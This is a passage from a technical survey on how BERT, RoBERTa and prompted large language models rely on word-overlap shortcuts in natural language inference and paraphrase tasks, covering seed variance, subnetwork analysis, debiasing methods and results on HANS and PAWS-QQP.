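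Group membership explains only about 29% of the variance in lexical overlap scores across all 100 models, as estimated from the standard deviations within each group (11 points in the larger and 3.3 in the smaller). Most of the spread is within the larger group. A model's exact position relative to the centres of the two groups predicts its score better, with a correlation of 0.65 even in a check that used half as many development pairs. How sharply the loss rises around a model was a poor predictor of its HANS score.

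The QQP result is much weaker evidence about word order. F1 combines precision and recall, and it normally treats "paraphrase" as the positive class. A program that answered "paraphrase" to every pair in PAWS-QQP would then get

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.282\times 1}{0.282+1}\approx 44.0\%$$

which is slightly better than the average of either group. The groups also differ more clearly on QQP itself, relative to the spread within them, than on PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the PAWS heuristic may not be the right description of what separates the QQP models.

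They also followed the QQP models during fine-tuning. Some models near the border between the groups drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. Continuing the same training may therefore not fix every poor run.

The barriers depend on more than the MNLI dataset. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant loss between models from different groups, so the two basins are separate only along straight lines. RoBERTa models showed no clear groups, and BERT's groups largely disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. The BERT result suggests that the classifier's random starting weights help send some runs into the smaller basin.

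### Joining the layers of different models

Model stitching can locate where two networks differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They ran the first $l$ layers of one model, $f$, and passed the output directly to the remaining layers of another, $g$:

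$$\text{stitched model}=g_{>l}\circ f_{\le l}$$

The researchers added no connecting layer and did no further training, so the upper layers received the other model's output unchanged. They then measured MNLI accuracy in 190 comparisons, pairing models within each group of ten and across the groups.

Switching from one model to another after an early layer barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups the two came from. Once the lower model supplied more than 75% of the layers (nine of BERT-base's twelve), joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, but joining two good models or two bad ones still had almost no effect. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs also showed that the difference between good and bad models was in the late layers.

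Brown and colleagues conclude that the models build similar features in their early layers and develop a heuristic or a syntactic strategy only near the end of the network. The similarity of the early layers is less surprising given that all 100 models began with identical BERT weights and the randomly initialised classifier sits on top of the last layer. The drop between groups is more informative, since pairs within a group had also started with different classifiers. But the experiment tested the stitched models only on MNLI, so it does not establish that exchanging the last three layers would make a model that does poorly on HANS do well.

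### Subnetworks inside one model

The heuristic and the better strategy could be two separate mechanisms that compete during training. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for such mechanisms inside single fine-tuned BERTs. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted mix of the words. The researchers searched for sets of heads they could switch off while the rest of the network still reproduced the full model's answers. To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average over the training data. They repeated the search with 12 seeds.

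With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. Their accuracy on non-entailed clauses after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, and subnetworks that did well on one construction often did badly on another. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still got about 75% on MNLI but followed the heuristics almost completely.

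However, all the subnetworks shared nine of the 144 heads, so they were not separate mechanisms. Four of these nine heads connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. If these heads only implemented the heuristic, removing them should have improved the HANS scores. The table gives percentage accuracy after removing heads from the full model.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) |
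|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 |
| One head in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| That head and two others | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 |

The better strategy evidently depends on the overlap detectors. This makes sense, because a model has to find the doctor in both sentences before it can check whether the doctor has the same role in each. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that the smallest subnetwork that could match the model on HANS grew as the model learned to generalise. They conclude that BERT first learns simple features and then adds heads that build on them.

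The results for QQP were similar, but accuracy was lower. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and removing the same layer-4 head cut accuracy on PAWS-QQP non-paraphrases from 14.8% to 3.3%. RoBERTa's subnetworks also shared a core set of heads, although removing single heads from it did less damage. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with billions of weights may work differently.

### Chance and the shortcut explanation

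Repeated runs support the shortcut explanation for subsequences and constituents, where all 100 BERTs scored low, as expected if the training data leave little alternative to the heuristic. They qualify it for lexical overlap, where HANS scores varied widely despite almost identical MNLI scores, as expected if several rules fit the data about equally well. Most of MNLI's counterexamples are of this type, and there may be enough of them for some runs to learn from, but too few for every run to do so.

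The same data and architecture can therefore produce a model that fails on every subject-object swap and one that gets two thirds of them right. The BERT that Bhaskar and colleagues analysed got 87%, but it was a case-sensitive version trained for five passes over MNLI. Training on MNLI makes the shortcut likely but not inevitable. The tendency is still strong for BERT-base, since even the best of the 100 runs barely beat guessing on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

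### Comparing architectures from a few runs

Suppose two architectures are equally good on average, and that both vary between runs as much as BERT does on non-entailed lexical overlap. If a researcher trains each of them $n$ times and compares the means, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$12\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With one run each, this is 17 points. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a difference of at least 10 points, assuming scores are normally distributed.

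| Runs per architecture | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Chance of a difference of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 19% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 6% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1% |

A single run of each would therefore suggest a clear winner more often than not, although neither is better. An unlucky researcher could compare a BERT run that scores 55% with another that scores 5% and wrongly attribute the 50-point difference to a change in design. Differences between training programs, such as the one Bhargava and colleagues found for BERT-base, are a further source of variation.

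Overall HANS accuracy is steadier, so fewer runs are enough, but it does not show which constructions changed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base averaged 62.3% over ten runs and RoBERTa-base 72.5%. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so chance in fine-tuning cannot account for it. BERT-large, at 72.4%, was indistinguishable from RoBERTa-base. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance along with the mean, because a large covariance means that accuracy on many test examples rises and falls together.

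All 100 fine-tuned BERTs started from the same pre-trained weights, so averaging over them does not remove the effect of chance in pre-training. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pre-training would increase the variation further. A comparison between BERT and RoBERTa that uses only the released weights therefore covers just one pre-training run of each model, however many times each is fine-tuned.

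## Training methods that discount the shortcut

Debiasing methods leave the training sentences unchanged but alter how a model learns from them, so that it relies less on a shortcut. They can therefore be used to test the shortcut explanation. If BERT fails on HANS because relying on word overlap is an easy way to reduce the training loss, removing that benefit should raise accuracy on the examples where overlap predicts the wrong label.

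### The product of experts

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, train two models in turn. The first, the biased model, receives only features connected with the shortcut, such as which words the two sentences share. Its weights then stay fixed. The second, the main model, is an ordinary BERT that reads both sentences. During its training, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

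$$p_a(y\mid x)=\frac{p_s(y\mid b)\,p_d(y\mid x)}{\sum_k p_s(k\mid b)\,p_d(k\mid x)}$$

Here $b$ stands for the overlap features, $p_s$ for the biased model and $p_d$ for the main model. Training minimises $-\log p_a$ of the correct label, and only the main model makes predictions at test time.

Each training pair raises the main model's score for the correct label by an amount proportional to the pair's "pull", $1-p_a(y)$. Suppose the main model is untrained and gives each of MNLI's three labels a probability of 1/3. Suppose also that, for pairs with full word overlap, the biased model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The table applies these values to the 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the overlap heuristic and the 261 that contradict it.

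| | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of one entailed pair | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Pull of one counterexample | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Combined pull of 2,158 entailed pairs | 1,439 | 216 |
| Combined pull of 261 counterexamples | 174 | 248 |

The pushes on the "entailment" score now almost cancel. The 2,158 entailed pairs raise it by 216 in total, and the 261 counterexamples lower it by 0.9 each, or 235 in total. If the biased model gave "entailment" a probability of exactly 89.2%, its actual share of these pairs, the pushes would cancel completely. Learning that full overlap usually means entailment would then not reduce the main model's loss. The model could reduce the loss only by finding something that separates the counterexamples from the entailed pairs.

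He and colleagues justify the method by assuming that, for a given label, the overlap features are independent of all the other evidence $g$ in the pair. In that case

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid b)\,p(g\mid y)$$

and the main model has to supply only the second factor. The assumption is doubtful for the pairs in HANS, because whether two nouns have swapped roles is a meaningful question only if both sentences contain them.

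The method also needs counterexamples in the training data. In one experiment, He and colleagues put the name of a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis, and made it random in the test data. When the name was correct for 90% of the training pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while debiased ones lost at most about 5. When it was always correct, all the models did no better than chance, because a biased model that predicts every training label correctly and with full confidence leaves the main model no gradient to learn from.

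### First results on HANS

He and colleagues tried several biased models with BERT-base. One used overlap features, sentence length and negation, and predicted "entailment" for every HANS pair. Another was given only the hypothesis, so it had no information about overlap. They also tried a cruder alternative to the product of experts, deleting every training pair that the biased model labelled correctly. They report F1 scores for each label, which determine the accuracies because HANS is balanced. Each HANS cell in the table gives the percentage correct on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

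| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 99 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 6 |
| Product with overlap features | 81.7 | 87 / 62 | 96 / 27 | 94 / 47 |
| Product with hypothesis-only model | 84.3 | 96 / 69 | 98 / 14 | 100 / 26 |
| Pairs solved by overlap features deleted | 51.7 | 5 / 96 | 2 / 98 | 5 / 99 |

With overlap features, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises much more than its accuracy on entailed pairs falls. The gap (the two accuracies added together, minus 100) goes from 3 to 49 on lexical overlap, so BERT has become better at telling the labels apart. Decomposable Attention is a useful control because it ignores word order. On the lexical overlap pairs, the same method lowers its accuracy from about 100% to 78% on entailed pairs and raises it from about 0% to 19% on non-entailed pairs, which gives a gap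 of −3. Discounting the shortcut makes this model predict entailment less often, but the model still can't tell the labels apart because it has no information about word order.

In the last row, the correction goes too far. With the easy pairs removed, most of the remaining high-overlap pairs are non-entailment, so BERT learns to treat high overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

The hypothesis-only result fits the overlap explanation poorly, because a biased model with no access to overlap improved the lexical overlap scores more than one designed to capture it. Longer training and variation between seeds may have contributed. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes over the data with the product of experts but only four without it, and longer training alone raises HANS scores. Accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap also varies widely between seeds. It varies much less on the other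 two parts, where the overlap features did clearly better, with 27% against 14% on subsequences and 47% against 26% on constituents. Those two parts are therefore better evidence that discounting overlap itself has an effect.

### Reweighting and confidence regularisation

Example reweighting uses the biased model more simply, multiplying each pair's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label. The weights in the example above are therefore 0.10 and 0.95. At the start of training, this produces the same balance between the two groups as the product of experts, but the methods diverge as the main model improves. If the main model gives a "neutral" counterexample the correct label with 90% probability, the remaining pull under reweighting is 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. In the product, the biased model's 90% for "entailment" still offsets the main model's answer, so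 the pull is 0.51. The product of experts therefore maintains a substantial pull until the main model is confident enough to outweigh the biased one.

Both methods learn little from pairs that the shortcut solves, which can lower accuracy on ordinary data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to avoid this with confidence regularisation. They first train a BERT in the usual way as a "teacher". For each training pair, they flatten the teacher's probabilities $\hat p$ according to the biased model's probability $\beta$ for the correct label:

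$$\tilde p_j=\frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

A second BERT then learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct label 98% and the other two 1% each, the correct label's new target is 44% when $\beta=0.9$ and 97% when $\beta=0.05$. The second BERT therefore still learns the right answer on shortcut pairs, but with low confidence.

Utama and colleagues ran each method on BERT-base five times. In this table, each HANS score averages entailed and non-entailed pairs.

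| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Product of experts | about 73 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 73.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 |

The product of experts lowered accuracy on the matched MNLI test set by 1.6 points, while confidence regularisation left it unchanged. Almost all of the improvement on HANS came from the subsequence and constituent cases. All 100 BERTs in the repeated-runs experiment did badly on the non-entailed pairs in these cases, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the improvement.

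Some of the improvement is unrelated to overlap, however. When Utama and colleagues trained the second BERT on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, it scored 64.4% on HANS, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 8 for the full method. Reweighting by the flattened probability of the correct label, without copying the rest of the teacher's output, gave 65.3%.

They also added the biased model back at test time, combining it with a main model trained with the product of experts. MNLI accuracy returned to its ordinary level, but performance on HANS became poor again. Most of the accuracy lost on MNLI had therefore come from the shortcut.

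### Methods that need no description of the shortcut

The overlap features work because researchers already knew about the overlap heuristic. *Learning from others' mistakes* replaces these features with a "weak learner", a BERT with only 4 million weights, trained on the same MNLI pairs as the main model. Such a small network learns mainly shortcuts, so its confident errors should point to counterexamples. Of the 1,000 training pairs that the weak learner got most confidently wrong, it answered "entailment" to 51%, and in most of those the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. It answered "contradiction" to most of the others, which had a negation in the hypothesis. The weak learner had thus picked up both known shortcuts, although its training did not specify either.

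The weak learner must not be too capable. When it was a BERT with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI. A more capable weak learner solves most ordinary pairs, so the main model learns mostly from the pairs the weak learner gets wrong.

Instead of training a biased model beforehand, Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, set two networks against each other. A small auxiliary network $g_\phi$ gives every training pair a weight, and the main model $f_\theta$ minimises the weighted loss while the auxiliary tries to maximise it:

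$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\sum_i g_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

The auxiliary does best by giving high weights to pairs on which the main model has a high loss. These tend to be counterexamples to the shortcuts, which the main model has already learned in three initial passes of ordinary training. Korakakis and Vlachos add a constant to each weight so that easy pairs still count. Without the constant, HANS accuracy stayed about the same but MNLI accuracy fell further. When they reversed the weights, so that the hardest pairs got the lowest, MNLI accuracy returned to its level under ordinary training and HANS accuracy fell, which shows that the emphasis on hard pairs was responsible for the gain.

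InterpoLL, the method that Korakakis and colleagues also tested on MNLI without its shortcut pairs, changes the model's internal representations. A small BERT first divides the training set into pairs it labels correctly ("majority") and pairs it gets wrong ("minority"). Whenever the main model processes a majority pair $x_i$, the program mixes in the final-layer vector of a random minority pair $x_j$ with the same label:

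$$z_i=(1-\lambda)f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda f_{\text{enc}}(x_j),\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

For example, the method might mix two entailed pairs, one with high word overlap and one with low. The label stays correct, but signs of overlap in the vector predict it less reliably.

*UNMASK* again starts from explicit patterns, but a language model proposes them, so researchers don't need to know the shortcut beforehand. The version that does best on HANS uses a product of experts with the patterns that the classifier relies on, and gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, such as high overlap paired with the label "neutral".

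### Results on HANS, PAWS-QQP and ordinary data

The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent with ordinary training and with each method. Each comparison uses figures from a single paper. The first two rows come from Utama and colleagues, who report QQP and PAWS-QQP results separately for each label, so the table shows their average weighted by each label's share.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
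|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, overlap features | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 → 69.2 | 91.0 → 88.8 | 34.4 → 55.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | 91.0 → 89.1 | 34.4 → 39.9 |
| Product of experts, weak learner | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 | – | – |
| The same, plus ordinary loss | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 | – | – |
| Minimax training | 84.4 → 83.6 | 62.6 → 72.8 | 90.8 → 87.9 | 36.0 → 53.7 |
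| InterpoLL | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 | 90.2 → 89.8 | 33.8 → 56.9 |
| *UNMASK*, best version | within 1.2 points | 52.4 → 65.0 | – | – |

InterpoLL has the highest scores on both test sets and loses little accuracy on ordinary data. Korakakis and colleagues also reran nine earlier methods. These scored between 69.7% and 72.5% on HANS, so the choice among them mattered less than it appears from the separate papers.

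Some methods' results vary widely between studies. Confidence regularisation scored about 40% on PAWS-QQP in Utama and colleagues' experiments but 52.7% in the rerun. Another of the nine methods retrains only the final classifier, on groups balanced by pattern and label. It scored 72.3% on HANS in the rerun, but *UNMASK* found no useful gain from it on BERT.

The methods raise PAWS-QQP accuracy by up to 23 points, but none reaches the 72% of a program that always answers "not a paraphrase". Utama and colleagues give the results for each label:

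| Training of BERT-base on QQP | Paraphrases (%) | Non-paraphrases (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 7 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 21 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 21 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 | 11 |

Learned-mixin is a product of experts in which the main model also learns how much to rely on the biased model for each pair. It raised BERT's accuracy on non-paraphrases by 42 points but lowered its accuracy on paraphrases by 27. BERT did get better at separating the two kinds of pair, but much less than the 42-point gain suggests. There are no separate accuracy figures for paraphrases and non-paraphrases for minimax training or InterpoLL, so their gains on PAWS-QQP could also come largely from answering "paraphrase" less often.

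QQP provides little training signal for these methods. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone gave the right label for almost 80% of the training pairs. The biased model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP pairs, compared with 12% of MNLI pairs. Most of the flattened targets were therefore close to uniform, and the second BERT learned very little from them. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training set helped, and confidence regularisation then reached 77% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 72% for ordinary training.

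### Better discrimination or a different default answer

*Learning from others' mistakes* collects results from several versions of the product of experts trained on MNLI. They include those of Christopher Clark and colleagues (2019) and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (2020), and a later one by Utama and colleagues in which the biased model is a BERT-base trained on only 2,000 pairs.

| Version | Entailed HANS pairs (%) | Non-entailed HANS pairs (%) | Gap |
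|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 98.1 | 26.7 | 25 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 96.0 | 33.3 | 29 |
| Christopher Clark and colleagues | 64.7 | 71.2 | 36 |
| Utama and colleagues, 2,000 pairs | 86.1 | 55.2 | 41 |
| Weak learner | 81.1 | 56.4 | 38 |
| Weak learner, plus ordinary loss | 94.5 | 41.4 | 36 |

The debiased models differ mostly in how readily they answer "entailment". Their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs ranges from 33% to 71%, but the gap varies much less, from 29 to 41. Measured by the gap, all of them do modestly better than ordinary training.

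The weak-learner results show where the improvement occurs. Each cell gives the percentage correct on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

| Training of BERT-base | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 / about 52 | 99.2 / 10.0 | 99.4 / 17.8 |
| Weak learner | 71.9 / 74.6 | 85.9 / 35.7 | 85.6 / 53.5 |
| Weak learner, plus ordinary loss | 90.2 / 66.0 | 97.0 / 18.0 | 96.3 / 40.1 |

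On lexical overlap, training with the weak learner raised accuracy by about 22 points on the non-entailed pairs and lowered it by 28 on the entailed ones. The models predicted entailment less often for both kinds of pair, which is the shift in label preference described among the rival explanations. The gap between the two rates of predicting entailment fell slightly, from about 52 points to 47, although scores varied by more than 10 points between runs. The gap rose from 9 to 22 on subsequences and from 17 to 39 on constituents, so there the models did get better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

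### Tuning and label noise

Many of these methods have settings that trade accuracy on ordinary data for accuracy on HANS. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the setting is the weight of the ordinary loss. Minimax training worked well on the challenge sets when the main model first trained normally for two or three passes, and did worse when this period was shorter or longer. InterpoLL depends on the range of $\lambda$, and the other ranges that Korakakis and colleagues tried did much worse.

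Researchers cannot use MNLI's development set to make these choices, because accuracy on it is usually highest without debiasing. If they choose by HANS score, they are tuning on the test set, and the published score probably overstates how well the method would work on a shortcut that nobody has built a test for. Utama and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving learned-mixin at its default setting, and their own method has nothing to tune. The use of overlap features is a subtler form of tuning, since researchers chose them after results on HANS had shown that they mattered.

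Methods that emphasise hard pairs also emphasise mislabelled ones. *Learning from others' mistakes* notes that its model's confident errors overlap with a group of MNLI pairs in which other researchers had found many wrong labels. Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training pairs wrong labels and report that MNLI accuracy fell to 35–38% for four earlier debiasing methods and to 65% for InterpoLL. However, accuracy with ordinary training also fell, from 84.9% to 41.8%. That drop is hard to believe, because MNLI's own labels are probably wrong about as often and BERT still gets 84% on it. Something besides the added noise may have gone wrong in the experiment.

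### Other shortcuts, and what debiased models encode

A model that stops using one shortcut may switch to another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by building six datasets with two planted cues each. They debiased BERT against one cue, a particular word or number. The debiasing method had no information about the second, hidden cue, which was a match between the two inputs. Both cues were independent of the feature that determined the right answer. The table shows how often BERT's predictions agreed with the hidden cue on the three datasets with English sentences. A model that ignored the cue would agree with it 50% of the time.

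| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Resolving a pronoun | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

All three methods greatly reduced reliance on the targeted cue, but the first two made BERT rely more on the hidden cue. On test pairs with neither cue, accuracy on synonyms and antonyms stayed between 67% and 70%, so the debiased models had not become better at the task. The switch also occurred in the logic task, which BERT could solve almost perfectly without cues. Because these datasets are artificial and have strong cues, the results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it does in MNLI.

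HANS would not detect a switch from overlap to negation words, since its templates do not test negation. He and colleagues also used other test sets, one of which appends "and true is true" to reduce overlap, so a model that relies on overlap should miss entailments. When they debiased BERT with overlap features, its F1 score on those entailments fell from 19% to 15%. They suspect that the odd phrase affects the model in other ways, but the result still means that an improvement on HANS may not carry over to another test of the same shortcut.

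Researchers can also test whether a debiased model's representations still encode the shortcut. According to Ravichander and colleagues, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing a model against a shortcut may make its representations encode that shortcut more strongly. Korakakis and colleagues repeated this kind of test on MNLI models, using the minimum description length described earlier. Their measure, compression, is higher when a classifier can more easily extract the shortcut feature from the representations.

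| Training of BERT-base | Overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Weak learner | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Minimax training | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 |

A good model can still have information about overlap, so this is not a paradox. Bhaskar and colleagues found that BERT's better strategy on HANS depends on its overlap detectors, so a debiased BERT might represent overlap more clearly because it makes better use of that information. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that a model does not necessarily use everything a classifier can extract from it. InterpoLL improves HANS scores without encoding overlap more strongly, but its encoding values are within the margin of error of those from ordinary training, so it did not remove the information either.

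*UNMASK* tried erasing the shortcut directions from the representations. RoBERTa-base then got 95% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, but its average accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 59%, and the gap over all of HANS fell from 49 to 31. On BERT-base, the gap rose from 5 to 12, but MNLI accuracy dropped by about 15 points.

A model can also rely less on a shortcut without learning the intended rule. In *UNMASK*'s editing test, retraining only the final classifier reduced the effect of the patterns BERT had been using by 62% on average, but hardly helped on HANS. A product of experts reduced that effect less, by 52%, but raised HANS accuracy by 11 points.

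### RoBERTa and larger models

*UNMASK* applied the same methods to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. The table gives percentages for ordinary training and for the best debiasing method on each model.

| Model and training | Not entailed: lexical | Not entailed: subseq. | Not entailed: const. | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT-base, debiased | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 65.0 |
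| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, debiased | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 78.6 |

Ordinary RoBERTa beats the best debiased BERT on every part, so switching to a better pre-trained model helps more than debiasing BERT. Debiasing still adds 4 points to RoBERTa's overall score, mostly through better discrimination, since the gap rises from 49 to 57.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT. According to the settings listed in *UNMASK*, ordinary BERT received about 1,900 weight updates, while RoBERTa received about 4,400. BERT's learning rate was set to rise gradually over the first 2,000 updates, so if the paper counts updates in the usual way, training ended before the rate reached its full value. Such short training would help explain why BERT's ordinary score is so low.

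The methods also help larger models. InterpoLL raised HANS accuracy by 4 to 7 points on eight models, the largest with 3 billion weights. ELECTRA-large, one of the eight, rose from 76.2% to 81.8%, a smaller gain than BERT-base's 13 points. On PAWS-QQP, the eight models gained 9 to 17 points, but the best reached 65.1%, below the 72% baseline.

These gains should be compared with a strong baseline. The last column of the table gives results from Bhargava and colleagues, who fine-tuned several of the same models in the ordinary way with their own training program. All figures are overall HANS accuracy in percent.

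| Model | Method | Ordinary, same paper | With the method | Ordinary, Bhargava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Confidence regularisation | 61.1 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| BERT-base | Minimax training | 62.6 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT-base | InterpoLL | 62.4 | 75.6 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | Minimax training | 71.6 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| BERT-large | InterpoLL | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | *UNMASK*, best version | 74.5 | 78.6 | 77.7 |
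| RoBERTa-large | Minimax training | 74.9 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | InterpoLL | 74.7 | 80.1 | 82.1 |

Only minimax training and InterpoLL on BERT-base clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning with the better program. On RoBERTa-large, both do worse than it. Debiasing might still improve results when combined with that program, but these papers compare it only with their own weaker baselines.

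## Large language models on HANS, PAWS and similar tests

People usually give a large language model the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, instead of fine-tuning it on MNLI or QQP. The models of 2022 to 2024 mostly did better than BERT on HANS and PAWS, but many still answered "entailment" or "duplicate" too often when the words matched. This suggests that MNLI and QQP are not the only source of the overlap shortcut.

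### How a model answers from a prompt

A large language model predicts how a text continues. To test it on NLI, a researcher can give it a prompt containing the premise, the hypothesis and "Yes or No?", then compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. A prompt without solved examples is zero-shot, and one with a few is few-shot.

A handful of MNLI examples can hardly teach the overlap heuristic by repetition. Only 0.6% of MNLI pairs overlap fully, so the chance that 16 random examples include at least one is

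$$1-(1-0.0062)^{16}\approx 9\%$$

A bias towards overlap must therefore usually come from somewhere else. It may come from the pre-training text, where a sentence that repeats another's words perhaps usually agrees with it. It may also come from instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, possibly including MNLI and QQP. The examples in the prompt can also push a model towards one answer.

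Prompted models score lower than fine-tuned models on ordinary data because fine-tuning also teaches a dataset's labelling conventions, such as where MNLI separates "neutral" from "contradiction". A prompted model's drop from MNLI to HANS can therefore look small simply because its MNLI score is low.

### GPT-3 in 2022

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on HANS and PAWS after giving it 16 random examples from MNLI or QQP. They compared it with fine-tuned models whose scores are identical to those Tu and colleagues reported, so the PAWS set is almost certainly PAWS-QQP. The figures are percentages.

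| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-3, 16 examples | 77.6 | 75.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

Si and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 is more robust because its scores drop less. On HANS, its score does drop less, but RoBERTa-large still scores higher. On PAWS, GPT-3 scores 73.7%, far above both other models but barely above the 72% from always answering "not a paraphrase". With only four examples, it scores 80.5%, clearly above that baseline, but its QQP score falls to 78.2%.

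Size alone does not explain the PAWS result. An earlier GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters scored 42.4% with the same number of examples, and one with 6.7 billion scored 32.1%.

The three parts of HANS gave very different results. The gap is again the sum of the two accuracies minus 100.

| Part of HANS | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | 85 |
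| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 38 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 29 |

On lexical overlap, GPT-3 did better on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones, the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. On subsequence and constituent pairs, it still favoured "entailment". The mix of counterexamples in MNLI could explain why fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 have the same weakness. That explanation works less well for GPT-3, which saw 16 MNLI examples, unless MNLI was also in its earlier training data. Subsequence and constituent pairs may be harder, or pre-training may favour those two heuristics. Si and colleagues think pre-training is the likely source but did not test this.

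### Prompting and fine-tuning at equal size

GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa, so its results do not separate the effect of prompting from that of size. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. They used seven OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion weights and share their training data. They gave each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or as a fine-tuning set, and tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They repeated this with ten sets of examples.

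The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored than prompting on HANS, for examples from MNLI and from RTE. Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, and the result depends on which one the researchers keep.

| Model size (weights) | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on ordinary data | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on HANS | RTE, checkpoint chosen on ordinary data | RTE, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
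|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 13 billion | 8 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 30 billion | 0 | 10 | −2 | 6 |

Among the smaller models, fine-tuning led prompting by at most 3 points when the checkpoint was chosen on ordinary data. Fine-tuning therefore does not inherently generalise worse than prompting. The claim that fine-tuning is better at 30 billion parameters depends on choosing the checkpoint by its HANS score, which a user could not do without already knowing the shortcut.

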